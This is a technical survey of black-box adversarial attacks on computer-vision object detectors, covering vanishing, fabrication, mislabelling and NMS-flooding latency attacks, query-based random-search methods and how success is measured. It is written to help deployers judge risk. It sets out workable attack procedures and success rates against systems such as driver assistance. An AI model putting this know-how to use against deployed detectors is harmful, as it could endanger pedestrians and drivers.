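# Black-box adversarial attacks on object detectors: their reach, their effects and the risk to organisations that deploy detection systems

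## Object detectors and the attacker who cannot see inside them

In computer vision, an object detector is a trained model that finds particular kinds of things in an image, such as people, cars or road signs, and marks where each one is. It returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Organisations use detectors in driver assistance, video surveillance, vehicle counting and inspection. The organisation that runs a detection system is its deployer, whether or not it built the model.

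An evasion attack deliberately changes a trained model's input to make the model err, without changing the model itself. It is a black-box attack if the attacker does this without using the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its gradients (which show how the output would shift if each input value changed slightly) or any other internal value. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interfaces that a system offers for normal use. How far such an attacker can get depends a good deal on how the detector processes an image between the camera and the final list of detected objects.

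### From a street photograph to a list of boxes

Suppose an object detector receives a photograph of a street with two overlapping cars, a pedestrian and a stop sign. The software scales the image to a fixed size, often 640 by 640 pixels, and passes it to a neural network, which proposes far more boxes than there are objects. Recent versions of YOLO ("You Only Look Once", a widely used family of fast detectors) produce 8,400 candidates at that size, whatever the picture shows, according to *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026). Each candidate has four numbers that define its box, plus a score for every class the model was trained on. Some detectors add an objectness score, which *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes as a score for whether the box contains any object. In the simplest arrangement, the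 highest class score becomes the box's confidence score.

Nearly all of the 8,400 candidates cover road, wall or sky and score close to zero. A score threshold removes them; Gu and colleagues set theirs at 0.25. Duplicates remain, because neighbouring positions all respond to the same car, and the usual remedy is non-maximum suppression (NMS). This step takes the highest-scoring box, deletes the other boxes of the same class that overlap it strongly, moves on to the highest-scoring box still left, and repeats until it has dealt with all of them. With made-up figures, the street photograph might go like this:

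| Candidate box | Confidence score | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Near car | 0.91 | Kept |
| Near car again, 20 pixels to the right | 0.84 | NMS deletes it as a duplicate |
| Pedestrian | 0.77 | Kept |
| Second car, partly hidden | 0.40 | Kept, since it overlaps the near car only slightly |
| Stop sign | 0.21 | The score threshold removes it |

The final list has three entries. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) represents such a list as a table with one row per object and six columns for the class, four box coordinates and confidence score. The stop sign is missing from the list, even though no attacker was involved. It would have been included with a score of 0.26. An attacker can therefore make a sign vanish by lowering its score below the threshold, without making the network mistake it for something else.

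NMS measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the two boxes on the near car each measure 100 by 100 pixels and are offset horizontally by 20 pixels. They share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. If the IoU threshold is 0.5, NMS deletes the lower-scoring box. If the offset were 50 pixels, the boxes would share half their area, but their IoU would be only 5,000 / 15,000, or 0.33, and the system would report one car twice.

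Detectors differ in how they produce the candidates. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify and refine each region. One-stage detectors, such as SSD, RetinaNet and the YOLO family, predict boxes and classes in a single pass over the image, which makes them faster. Transformer-based detectors, beginning with DETR, output a fixed number of predictions, and training matches each real object to exactly one of them.

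That pairing makes duplicates rare enough that DETR and its successors need no NMS. Other designs have since adopted the idea. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write that most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on NMS, and they credit YOLOv10 with dropping it from the YOLO line. YOLO26 also drops it, but keeps an optional second branch of the older, dense kind. Deployers should know whether their detector uses NMS, because some attacks exploit it and cannot work without it.

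### Scoring a detector

Testers measure a detector's accuracy against hand-drawn boxes. A prediction counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the hand-drawn box exceeds a set value, most often 0.5. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If a set of images contains ten cars and the detector reports eight, six of them correctly, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.6. Lowering the score threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so testers plot precision against recall over a range of thresholds. The area under the curve for one class, such as cars, is the average precision for that class. The mean over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy score in this field. Many attack papers report their results as a drop in mAP.

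mAP scores from different papers may not be comparable, because papers define mAP differently and test on different images. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, reserve the name mAP for an average over several IoU thresholds, while Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, fix the threshold at 0.5. Winter and colleagues measured between 75.8 and 89.6 per cent for seven unattacked detectors on the Pascal VOC images, and Jocher and colleagues report 40.9 to 57.5 for YOLO26 on the COCO images, but this difference does not show that YOLO26 is the weaker model.

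The other trap, which matters more to deployers, is that mAP averages over every class and the whole range of score thresholds, while a working system runs at one threshold and must not miss certain objects. An attack that hides only stop signs might barely change the mAP of a detector with 80 classes.

### Evasion and the perturbation budget

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by stage. Evasion happens at deployment, when the attacker controls only the model's input. Poisoning happens during training and corrupts the training data or the model. Model extraction, or model theft, uses a deployed model's outputs to learn about the model and need not cause any error.

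Most research on evasion limits how much of the image an attacker may change. Write x for the clean image, δ for the change and x′ for the altered image. The usual limit is then

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

where i runs over every colour value of every pixel. The number ε is the perturbation budget: no single value may move by more than ε. Inside that limit the attacker looks for the change that makes the model most wrong:

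$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here f is the detector, y is the correct answer and 𝓛 is the loss, which training reduced and which grows as the output gets worse. A detector's loss typically adds separate terms for wrong classes, misplaced boxes and wrong objectness scores. An attacker who wants one particular false answer instead replaces y with that answer and tries to make the loss small.

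Budgets are usually expressed as fractions of 255, the maximum for an 8-bit colour value. Gu and colleagues treat 8/255 as the standard, which allows a value of 120 to become anything from 112 to 128. People generally do not notice a shift of this size. But a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million such values, and the attacker may change all of them at once, each in the direction that does most harm. The direction appears to matter far more than the amount. In a small check on six driving frames, Gu and colleagues added random noise at 8/255, and the number of objects detected hardly changed (7.5 per frame before, 7.3 and 7.7 after). A perturbation of the same size, optimised with full access to the model, raised it to 10.5. They call the result indicative only.

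Attacks on detectors often spend more than 8. Cai and colleagues tested 10, 20 and 30 out of 255.

Comparing papers by their stated ε is risky, though. Winter and colleagues found that Cai and colleagues use it as a strict bound on the finished image, that another method applies it to each step of the computation rather than to the total, and that a third, OSFD, produced changes of up to 7 when run with ε = 5. A smaller ε also does not guarantee a less visible change. On a learned measure of visible difference, where lower means harder to see, OSFD scored 0.19 with a largest change of 7, while the method of Cai and colleagues scored 0.11 with ε = 10. For an adversarial patch, which is a visible printed or pasted pattern, the limit is on the area instead of ε, and the attacker may change the pixels within that area as much as the printer allows.

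### What the attacker knows and what comes back

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, weights, gradients and training procedure. Few real attackers know this much, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, the main reason to study this case is that it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face. A grey-box attacker has some inside information, such as the architecture without the weights, or the value of the loss, while a black-box attacker has none. An attack is black-box if all the information it uses about the target comes through the interface that ordinary users have.

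Whether a model is a black box therefore depends on the attacker and the deployment, so the same model can be a black box in one case but not in another. Jocher and colleagues have published the code and trained models of YOLO26. Anyone who learns that a deployer runs one of those models unchanged can download it and mount a white-box attack.

Black-box access varies in how much information the attacker gets back. Some interfaces return boxes with confidence scores. An attacker who sees the score of a car fall from 0.91 to 0.88 after a small change to the image knows that the change helped and can build on it. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks score-based. Other interfaces return boxes and labels but no scores, which leaves only decision-based attacks. These are harder because most small changes to the image leave the label unchanged, and the attacker has to search for the point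 at which it flips. Both are query-based attacks, in which the attacker sends many altered images to the target and learns from its answers. According to Cai and colleagues, such attacks usually take hundreds or thousands of queries.

Often the attacker cannot see any of the target model's outputs and must rely on a transfer attack. The attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model (often called a "surrogate") to which they have full access, then uses it against the target in the hope that both models err in the same way. Attackers can also combine transfer with queries, either by training the substitute on the target's outputs or by refining a transferred perturbation with a few queries.

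Attackers also differ in what they can alter. A digital attacker can change the image file or video stream before it reaches the model, for example by uploading pictures to an online service or breaking into a camera network. A physical attacker can change only the scene, for example with a sticker on a sign or a pattern on a shirt, and has to accept how distance, light and the camera affect the captured image. Someone facing another organisation's camera usually cannot see the detector's output either, although an attacker who can buy the same product may be able to query their own copy.

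Even a digital attack depends on where the attacker can alter the image. Software resizes images before they reach the detector, and a perturbation that works when added after resizing may fail when added before it. Winter and colleagues tested a white-box attack called AFOG on DETR, which had an mAP of 80.3 per cent without any attack. On attacked images at the size AFOG works with, mAP fell to 13.2 per cent. When they scaled those images back to their original dimensions, it recovered to 66.6 per cent. Gu and colleagues kept their perturbation out of the grey bars that software adds to fit a camera frame into a square, because an attacker who tampers with the camera's picture could not control those bars.

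### An attack that is black-box only in name

Cai and colleagues use "blackbox" in the title of their paper, and their method is a good test of these definitions. The attacker has several substitute models and computes one perturbation that lowers a weighted sum of their losses for a false answer, such as "car" where a person stands. The attacker then tries the altered image on the target. If the target does not give the false answer, the attacker shifts the weight of one substitute up or down, recomputes the perturbation, and keeps whichever weight gives the smallest loss on the target. The whole procedure takes 5 to 20 queries.

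An ordinary interface does not return what an attacker needs to compute that loss on the target. A detector's training loss depends on raw outputs that the threshold and NMS later discard, and in a two-stage detector it also includes terms for the region proposals, which stay inside the model. Winter and colleagues rightly class the method as grey-box for this reason, although their taxonomy also lists it among the black-box attacks. An attacker might be able to approximate the loss from the boxes and scores that the interface does return. That would be a black-box attack, but a different one, and it might not work as well.

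The results of Cai and colleagues give some idea of how much tuning the attack to its target helps. At a perturbation budget of 10/255, with the weights balanced across the substitute models but not tuned to the target, the method is a pure transfer attack. It produced the chosen false label in 30.9 per cent of attempts on RetinaNet and 12.2 per cent on DETR. With tuning, and at most five queries, the rates rose to 53.2 and 29.0 per cent, though some of that gain must come from having five tries instead of one. For an attacker who sees only boxes and scores, the success rate on these two models probably lies between the two sets of figures.

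## How attacking a detector differs from attacking a classifier

An image classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, such as "stop sign", and an attack succeeds if that answer changes. An object detector returns a list of objects, which can be wrong in several ways at once. For a street scene, the list might omit a pedestrian and include a car that does not exist, but otherwise be correct. Whether the attack succeeded depends on what the attacker wanted.

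### Five ways to fail

The simplest failure is vanishing, where an object's score falls below the threshold and the detector no longer reports it, as happened with the stop sign in the street photograph. The Evaporate Attack, which Nguyen and colleagues list as black-box, searches for a perturbation that causes this. It uses a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation, two search methods that don't need gradients.

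Conversely, a fabrication attack raises the score of a candidate box on empty road or sky above the threshold, so the detector reports an object that does not exist. An attack called Daedalus fills a whole image with such boxes.

In mislabelling, the box is in the right place but has the wrong class. This is the effect most similar to fooling a classifier, except that a detector's picture usually contains other objects, which give context. The Context-Aware Transfer Attack, which Nguyen and colleagues also list as black-box, uses this context. By their description, the attacker picks "helper" objects that usually appear with the victim object and changes their labels as well as the victim's.

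Mislocation leaves the class alone and moves or resizes the box. A fairly small shift is enough for the usual test to count the object as missed, because a box that slides sideways by more than a third of its width has an IoU below 0.5 with its true position. ShiftAttack moves the box through NMS, according to Winter and colleagues. For most objects, the detector also produces some badly placed candidate boxes with lower scores. The attack raises those scores until a badly placed box outranks the good one, and NMS then deletes the good one as a duplicate. An ordinary interface never returns the badly placed candidates, so a black-box attacker would have to raise their scores without seeing them. Mislocation may also need a bigger change to the image. In the adversarial patch tests in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021), shifting the box took more patch area than changing the class.

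The fifth failure is delay. A latency attack slows the detector, usually by giving NMS more boxes to compare, though the list of detections may stay mostly correct.

### Flooding non-maximum suppression

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes a box only if it overlaps a higher-scoring one. In *Daedalus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) exploit this by changing the image so that the candidate boxes shrink while their scores rise towards 1. Once the boxes are too small to overlap, NMS keeps nearly all of them. On YOLOv3, at least 90 per cent of the reported boxes were false at the weakest setting, and up to 99.9 per cent at stronger ones. The detector's mAP fell from 45–59 per cent to 0–17.8 per cent. Soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, did not help, though they tested it on only one image. Each attacked image took about 22 minutes to compute.

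All of this needed the model's gradients. Wang and colleagues argue that the attack can work on a black box anyway, because developers reuse a few published models. Of 1,696 object detection projects they found on GitHub, 1,561 used one of seven models. They therefore computed a single perturbation on YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet together, and it flooded all three with false detections. This is still a white-box result, because they tested the perturbation on the same models they used to compute it. They claim that such an image can "break" 54.9 per cent of the projects, but that figure is the share of projects that use one of the three models, and they did not attack any of the projects. They also write that Daedalus images transfer poorly between detectors with different backbones (the part of the network that extracts features from the image). Nguyen and colleagues list Daedalus as white-box,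 which seems right.

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, used the same weakness to cause delay. They computed one perturbation on 1,500 driving images, and an attacker can add it to every frame of a video without further computation. It lifts as many candidates as possible just over the score threshold, shrinks their boxes and, optionally, tries to keep the real objects detected. The last aim competes with the first, as their results on YOLOv5 show:

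| Perturbation | Candidates reaching NMS | NMS time | Original objects still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Tries to keep real objects | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| Ignores real objects | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

On video, the stronger version raised the total time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which slowed the detector from about 40 frames a second to about 16. Shapira and colleagues call this a 251 per cent increase, but the new time is about 2.5 times the original, an increase of about 150 per cent.

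They also describe the worst-case running time of NMS as factorial, which would be catastrophic. Their own account of the algorithm makes it quadratic. If NMS never deletes anything, it compares the first of n boxes with n − 1 others, the next with n − 2, and so on:

$$(n-1)+(n-2)+\dots+1=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The measured times grow even more slowly. Between the table's two attacked rows, the number of candidates slightly more than doubles and the time slightly less than triples. The delay is also limited because a detector produces a fixed number of candidates. A recent YOLO model that produces 8,400 candidates cannot send 19,200 to NMS, and a detector without NMS has no such step to slow down.

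Phantom Sponges is also a white-box attack. When Shapira and colleagues tried the YOLOv5 perturbation on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, only 10 and 5 candidates per image reached NMS, and there was no delay. But those two models found only 10 and 5 per cent of the original objects, so the failed latency attack in effect worked as a vanishing attack. The perturbation was strong, though, and random noise of the same strength might have had much the same effect.

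A perturbation computed on YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 slowed all three. Another, computed on only two of them, slowed YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 but not YOLOv3. Shapira and colleagues label the two as YOLOv3 and YOLOv4. If that is right, the black-box attack on YOLOv5 succeeded, but the attack failed on YOLOv3, a model it was computed on, so I would guess that the label is a mistake.

*Steal Now and Attack Later* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents its method as the first black-box latency attack on object detectors. Overload, an earlier latency attack by the same four researchers, uses spatial attention to decide where in the image to add objects. Overload presumably needs access to the detector's internals, if the later attack is the first black-box one.

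In the black-box version, the attacker collects pieces of public photographs that detectors recognise as objects, pastes them into the cells of a grid laid over the target image, and fades them until the change fits the perturbation budget. The attacker queries the target detector up to 4,000 times to find which pasted objects it still reports. With a large budget of 32/255, the attack succeeded on 81 to 83 per cent of images against YOLOv8, 28 to 52 per cent against four other detectors and none against SSD300. At 8/255, its success rate never exceeded 9 per cent. At the largest budget, it worked on 15 to 18 per cent of images against Google's cloud vision service. It never worked against Microsoft's Azure service, which discards objects smaller than 5 per cent of the image.

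An attack succeeds here if it produces more than 20 extra objects, but Chen and colleagues did not measure any delay. In the experiments of Shapira and colleagues, about 9,000 extra candidates added 11 milliseconds to NMS, so 20 more would add almost nothing to that step. The black-box result is good evidence that an attack can make a detector report objects that aren't there. Those objects would cause a delay only if later software did substantial work on each one.

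### When a second box takes over

To hide an object from a detector, an attacker has to suppress every overlapping candidate box that could be reported for it, an obstacle that does not arise with classifiers. Suppose a detector produces two strongly overlapping boxes for one pedestrian, with scores of 0.92 and 0.85. Normally, non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the first and deletes the second. If an attack lowers the first score to 0.15, below a threshold of 0.25, NMS has no higher-scoring box that would cause it to delete the second. The detector therefore still finds the pedestrian, with a slightly different box and a score 0.07 lower.

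To make the pedestrian vanish, the attacker has to bring down every candidate that would do as a replacement. If C is the set of candidates that fit the pedestrian well enough, sᵢ the score of each and τ the threshold, the condition is

$$\max_{i \in C} s_i < \tau$$

C can be quite large. On unattacked Pascal VOC photographs, which usually show only a few objects, Shapira and colleagues counted about 50 candidates above the threshold per image. Mislabelling has the same problem. If the attack changes the 0.92 box's label to "car", NMS compares it only with other car boxes, so the 0.85 pedestrian box survives and the detector reports both.

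Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, name this as one of two main difficulties for a black-box attacker and designed their attack to disrupt a whole region instead of a single box. The problem remains even when the attacker has access to the inside of the model. The attack in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) works directly on a two-stage detector's region proposals, but it has to disturb them densely, because if it disturbs only some, the detector may pick others and still be right.

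Another idea is to add false boxes that suppress the replacements. Liang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, found on two detectors that removing correct boxes while adding false ones lowered mAP more than doing either alone. They attribute this to the false boxes blocking the replacements. This is possible, because NMS would delete a replacement if a higher-scoring false box of the same class overlapped it. But false boxes also lower mAP directly, by reducing precision, so the result does not show that the detectors missed more objects.

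### Does the search grow with the square of the image?

The other difficulty that Liang, Wu and colleagues name is the number of boxes. Two pixels at opposite corners fix a rectangle, so an image of d pixels contains on the order of d² possible boxes. They conclude that the complexity rises from O(d) for a classifier to O(d²) for a detector. (The notation describes how a quantity grows: if d doubles, O(d) doubles and O(d²) quadruples.)

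The count of rectangles is correct. An image of 640 by 640 pixels has 409,600 pixels and about 42 billion possible boxes. But no real detector scores them all, and a recent YOLO model scores 8,400. For YOLOv3, Wang and colleagues give enough detail to work out how the number grows. The model lays three grids over a 416 by 416 image, with cells 32, 16 and 8 pixels wide, and predicts three boxes per cell. The number of candidates is therefore

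$$N = 3\left(\frac{d}{32^2}+\frac{d}{16^2}+\frac{d}{8^2}\right) = \frac{63}{1024}\,d$$

which for d = 416² gives 10,647. Doubling the width and height of the image quadruples the pixels and also quadruples the candidates, so the growth is O(d). DETR's fixed number of predictions does not grow at all.

The comparison also mixes inputs with outputs. A classifier produces one set of class scores however large the image is, so the O(d) can only refer to its input, whereas the O(d²) refers to a detector's possible outputs. The attacker searches over the image's colour values, and there are equally many of those in both cases. A detector does give the attacker more outputs to control, but only the handful or few dozen candidates around an object matter for hiding it.

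### What the attacker gets to see

A black-box attacker also tends to learn less from each query to a detector. If a classifier has 80 classes and its interface returns all 80 scores, the attacker can see the score for "bicycle" rise from 0.02 to 0.03 while "pedestrian" still leads at 0.92. A detector typically returns only the box, the top class and one score for each object. Liang, Wu and colleagues place this case between the score-based and decision-based settings.

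NMS and the score threshold hide even more from the attacker. In the pedestrian example, the attacker sees only the larger of the two scores. While the first box scores 0.92, lowering the second from 0.85 to 0.60 does not change the output. If the second box is still at 0.85 when the first drops below it, lowering the first further has no visible effect either, because the interface now reports the second. An attacker who discards every change that has no visible effect will therefore discard some useful ones.

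An attacker trying to fabricate an object can't see scores below the detector's reporting threshold. Raising the score of a candidate on empty road from 0.02 to 0.20 is most of the way to a false object, but the interface doesn't show the increase. Chen and colleagues therefore start with pasted objects that the detector already reports, then fade them while trying to keep their scores above the threshold.

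Many classifiers also return only their top label, so attacking a detector is not always at a disadvantage in this respect. Detectors also return coordinates, which classifiers do not. Liang, Wu and colleagues use these in their attack, which tries to reduce the predicted box's overlap with the true box, instead of the object's score, while that score is above 0.90. One query also returns results from every part of the image, so an attacker can test changes in many places at once.

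### Are detectors harder to attack?

Detectors are arguably harder to attack than classifiers. The attacker has to suppress several bounding boxes for each object but sees only the strongest one. When Liang, Wu and colleagues adapted four query-based attacks from image classification, two of them barely lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN.

A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier, and an attacker who does not care which failure occurs can exploit any of them. The Phantom Sponges perturbation that failed to slow YOLOv3 still removed 90 per cent of its detections. In some cases, a smaller change in score is also enough to fool a detector. A distant pedestrian with a score of 0.30 is no longer detected once that score falls by a little over 0.05, whereas a classifier errs only when another class scores higher than the correct one.

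Most of the difficulty disappears when the attacker has full access to the model. Daedalus reduced mAP to zero, and Chen and colleagues report that white-box attacks met their 20-object criterion every time, with a smaller budget and fewer steps than the black-box version. This suggests that detectors are protected mainly by the attacker's limited access, not by any special stability. None of these experiments attacks a classifier and a detector with the same budget and number of queries, which a fair test would require. My guess is that a detector is harder for a black-box attacker to fool than a classifier if one particular pedestrian must vanish, and easier if any error will do.

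### Why success rates do not compare

A detector can fail in several ways, so researchers have to choose which failures count as a successful attack. Winter and colleagues report that Cai and colleagues count an image as a success if the detector gives the victim object the chosen false label, with an IoU above 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues cite a vanishing attack that counts as successful only if the detector loses every box in the image. In *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, a mislocation attack succeeds if no box of the right class reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the object. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful if it makes the detector find more than 20 extra objects.

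Suppose a photograph shows a pedestrian and two cars, and the attacker's chosen false label for the pedestrian is "car". The four rules judge the same outputs like this:

| What the detector reports | Chosen false label | Every box lost | No right-class box at IoU 0.5 | Over 20 extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian missing, cars correct | Failure | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Pedestrian labelled "car", cars correct | Success | Failure | Success | Failure |
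| Pedestrian's box shifted by 40% of its width | Failure | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Nothing at all | Failure | Success | Success | Failure |
| All three correct, plus 25 false cars | Failure | Failure | Failure | Success |

Every row is a success under at least one of the four rules, but none is a success under all of them. Even two rules for the same kind of attack can conflict. According to Winter and colleagues, ShiftAttack succeeds on an object only if the object has lost its correct box and a false box with the right label still overlaps it sufficiently. If the detector misses a pedestrian entirely, the attack therefore fails under ShiftAttack's rule but, on a literal reading, succeeds under the rule in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*.

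The denominators also differ. Cai and colleagues count images, while the ShiftAttack figure is based on objects, and one image may contain a dozen of them. "False positive rate" has two meanings as well. Wang and colleagues use it for the share of reported boxes that are false, which gives their figure of 99.9 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues define it as the share of negative cases that the detector wrongly reports, which is hard to apply to a detector because nobody can count the non-objects in a photograph. A deployer who reads that an attack "succeeds 80 per cent of the time" should find out how success was counted before using the figure.

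### Separating finding errors from naming errors

Winter and colleagues propose two scores that apply to any attack, whatever its aim. The first, AP-loc, is average precision computed as if all classes were one. A car labelled as a bus still counts as correct if the box is in the right place, so AP-loc measures whether the detector finds objects. Vanishing and fabrication attacks lower AP-loc, while pure mislabelling leaves it unchanged.

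The second is the classification success ratio (CSR). For each real object, the tester takes the highest-scoring box that overlaps it well enough and checks whether the class is right. CSR is the number of objects that pass, divided by the number of real objects:

$$\text{CSR}=\frac{\sum_{c} TP_c}{N_{GT}}$$

Here TP_c is the number of objects of class c that the detector both found and named correctly, and N_GT is the total number of real objects.

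CSR falls when a detector fails to find objects, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of such failures. Suppose a detector correctly finds and classifies ten real objects before any attack. One attack hides four of them, and a separate attack makes the detector assign four the wrong class. CSR is 0.6 in both cases because hidden objects stay in the denominator. AP-loc falls to about 0.6 under the first attack but stays at 1 under the second. Dividing by the number of objects found would measure classification alone, giving 6/6 for the first attack and 6/10 for the second. CSR is still useful, but only alongside AP-loc.

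Comparing the two scores shows what an attack damages. On YOLOv3, the mislabelling attack of Cai and colleagues lowered AP-loc by 19.5 per cent of its original value and CSR by 51.0 per cent. OSFD, which aims to cause errors of any kind, lowered them by 93.5 and 70.2 per cent respectively.

For Phantom Sponges the falls were only 10.1 and 11.4 per cent. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the attack's aim of keeping the real objects detected. However, they ran it with the settings that Shapira and colleagues used to switch that aim off. With those settings, YOLOv5 had kept only 3.7 per cent of its original detections on Pascal VOC images. The perturbation may instead have been much less effective on the benchmark's version of YOLOv3. Winter and colleagues saw this with an older attack, TOG, which cut mAP to 1.9 per cent on one implementation of YOLOv3 but only to 59.5 per cent on another.

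## Attacks that query the detector

The simplest query-based attack is random search. The attacker changes the image slightly, queries the detector, and keeps the change if the output moves closer to the intended result. Most query-based attacks that researchers have tried on detectors refine this method.

### Random search

Suppose the attacker wants the detector to miss the near car in the street photograph, which scores 0.91. The attacker first needs an objective, a number that measures how close the attack is to its goal. The car's score can serve as the objective, with lower scores being better. The attacker picks a random square of the image, shifts its colours as far as the perturbation budget allows, and sends the result to the detector. If the square lands on empty road, the score probably stays at 0.91 and the attacker discards the change. If the next square lands on the windscreen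 and the score drops to 0.88, the attacker keeps the change and tries further squares on top of it. If a third square raises the score to 0.90, the attacker discards that change.

Write δ for the perturbation so far, r for the random change and J for the objective. After trimming δ + r to fit the budget, the attacker applies the same rule at every query:

$$\delta \leftarrow \begin{cases}\delta+r & \text{if } J(x+\delta+r)<J(x+\delta)\\ \delta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

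This rule uses no gradient, so J can be anything the attacker can compute from the detector's output, such as a score, an overlap or a count of boxes. But each query tests only one proposal, and most proposals fail.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues designed the best-known version, Square Attack, for image classifiers in 2020. It tries altering squares at random positions, large at first and smaller later. Liang, Wu and colleagues adapted it to detectors along with three other attacks. Two of those, NES and ZO-SignSGD, estimate the gradient from the effects of many small random changes. On Faster R-CNN, they lowered mAP (on a scale from 0 to 1) only from 0.51 to 0.49 in about 4,000 queries, while Square Attack lowered it to 0.28. A likely reason is that a very small change barely affects the few boxes and scores that a detector reports, whereas a whole square at full strength often changes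 them noticeably.

### Searching where the objects are

The Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack (PRFA), which Liang, Wu and colleagues propose in the same paper, keeps this loop but changes what the attacker measures and where the attacker looks. Its objective adds one term for every pair of a reported box b and a true box g of the same class:

$$H=\sum_{(b,g)}\begin{cases}\text{IoU}(b,g) & \text{if } s_b\ge 0.90\\ \lambda\,(s_b-s'_b) & \text{if } s_b<0.90\end{cases}$$

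Here s_b is the box's score, s′_b is the best score of any other class, and λ is a weight. The attacker targets the box's position at 0.90 or above, and its score below that. If an interface returns only the top score, the attacker cannot see s′_b and could only try to lower s_b.

Perturbations computed with full access to a model tend to concentrate on the outlines of objects and a few critical points. PRFA therefore tries changes only where objects are likely to be. In the reported tests, it identified those areas from the target detector's output.

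Each proposal begins with a square, which at the start of the search covers 5 per cent of the image, or about 143 pixels across in a 640 by 640 picture. The attacker then reverses the sign of the change in one half of the square, so if the left half gets brighter, the right half gets darker. Liang, Wu and colleagues observed that a detector is more likely to break an object into several boxes if neighbouring parts of it carry different noise. The square's area halves at set points in the search, and after 2,000 queries it is about 25 pixels wide.

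The "parallel" in PRFA's name means that the attacker changes several places in one query. The attack starts with four rectangles and drops to two after 20 queries and one after 100, so it changes one place at a time for nearly all of a 4,000-query run. Even so, adding the parallel step to a square-shaped search near the objects lowered mAP from 0.26 to 0.22, while adding the sign flip lowered it only to 0.24. If the published schedule is right, the first 100 queries must matter a great deal.

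Liang, Wu and colleagues tested the attack on 100 COCO images with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and at most 4,000 queries per image. The table gives mAP, with the average number of queries in brackets. ATSS and FCOS are one-stage detectors.

| Detector | No attack | Square Attack | PRFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.28 (3,786) | 0.21 (3,331) |
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.23 (3,505) | 0.20 (3,500) |
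| YOLOv3 | 0.45 | 0.25 (3,192) | 0.24 (2,949) |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.21 (3,578) | 0.23 (3,395) |

PRFA clearly beat Square Attack on Faster R-CNN, but Square Attack did slightly better on FCOS. With only 100 images, the gaps on the other two detectors could easily be due to chance. Most of the damage seems to come from the random search with squares that both attacks use.

The average query counts are also close to the cap. If the images that finished early on Faster R-CNN took 2,000 queries each, about two-thirds of the images reached the cap.

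The mAP that fell from 0.51 to 0.21 is an average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it drops when boxes are loose as well as when objects are missed. At a threshold of 0.5, average precision fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and at 0.75 it fell from 0.57 to 0.19. The detector therefore still found many of the objects but drew their boxes badly, as expected from an attack that works on overlap first. Loose boxes are harmless to a deployer who counts cars, but they could matter a good deal to one who estimates distance from the box.

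Images that an attacker makes by querying one detector can also work on another. PRFA images made by querying FCOS lowered YOLOv3's mAP to 0.16, below the 0.24 that PRFA reached by querying YOLOv3 itself. Images made by querying Faster R-CNN lowered YOLOv3's mAP to 0.22. Liang, Wu and colleagues also computed perturbations on Faster R-CNN with three gradient-based transfer methods, which left YOLOv3's mAP higher, at 0.40 to 0.43. An attacker might therefore query a detector that nobody monitors and use the resulting images against another.

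### A head start from substitute models

Random search wastes many of its early queries because it has no useful perturbation to start from. GARSDC, an attack by Liang, Li and colleagues, starts with perturbations computed on substitute models and improves them by querying the target. It is a genetic algorithm that keeps a small population of perturbations, copies parts of the better ones into the others, and adds random mutations.

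The population has only two members. The attacker computes one on Faster R-CNN and the other on SSD, which have quite different backbones, hoping that at least one member will suit the target. In each round, the attacker picks a random part of the image, divides it into four, and improves each piece separately. The objective gives equal weight to removing correct boxes and keeping false ones.

Across six detectors, GARSDC used an average of 2,538 queries per image and PRFA used 3,551, a saving of 1,013, or 29 per cent. (The paper's text gives the saving as 980.) The reduction "by about 1000 times" claimed in the paper's abstract means about a thousand fewer queries, not a thousandfold reduction.

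The attack used fewer queries and also did more damage. mAP after the attack was about 0.12 lower on average than with PRFA, and on ATSS it fell to 0.04. Detection held up best for large objects, which in a driving scene are usually the near ones. On YOLOX, a more recent one-stage detector, average precision for large objects fell from 0.76 to 0.42.

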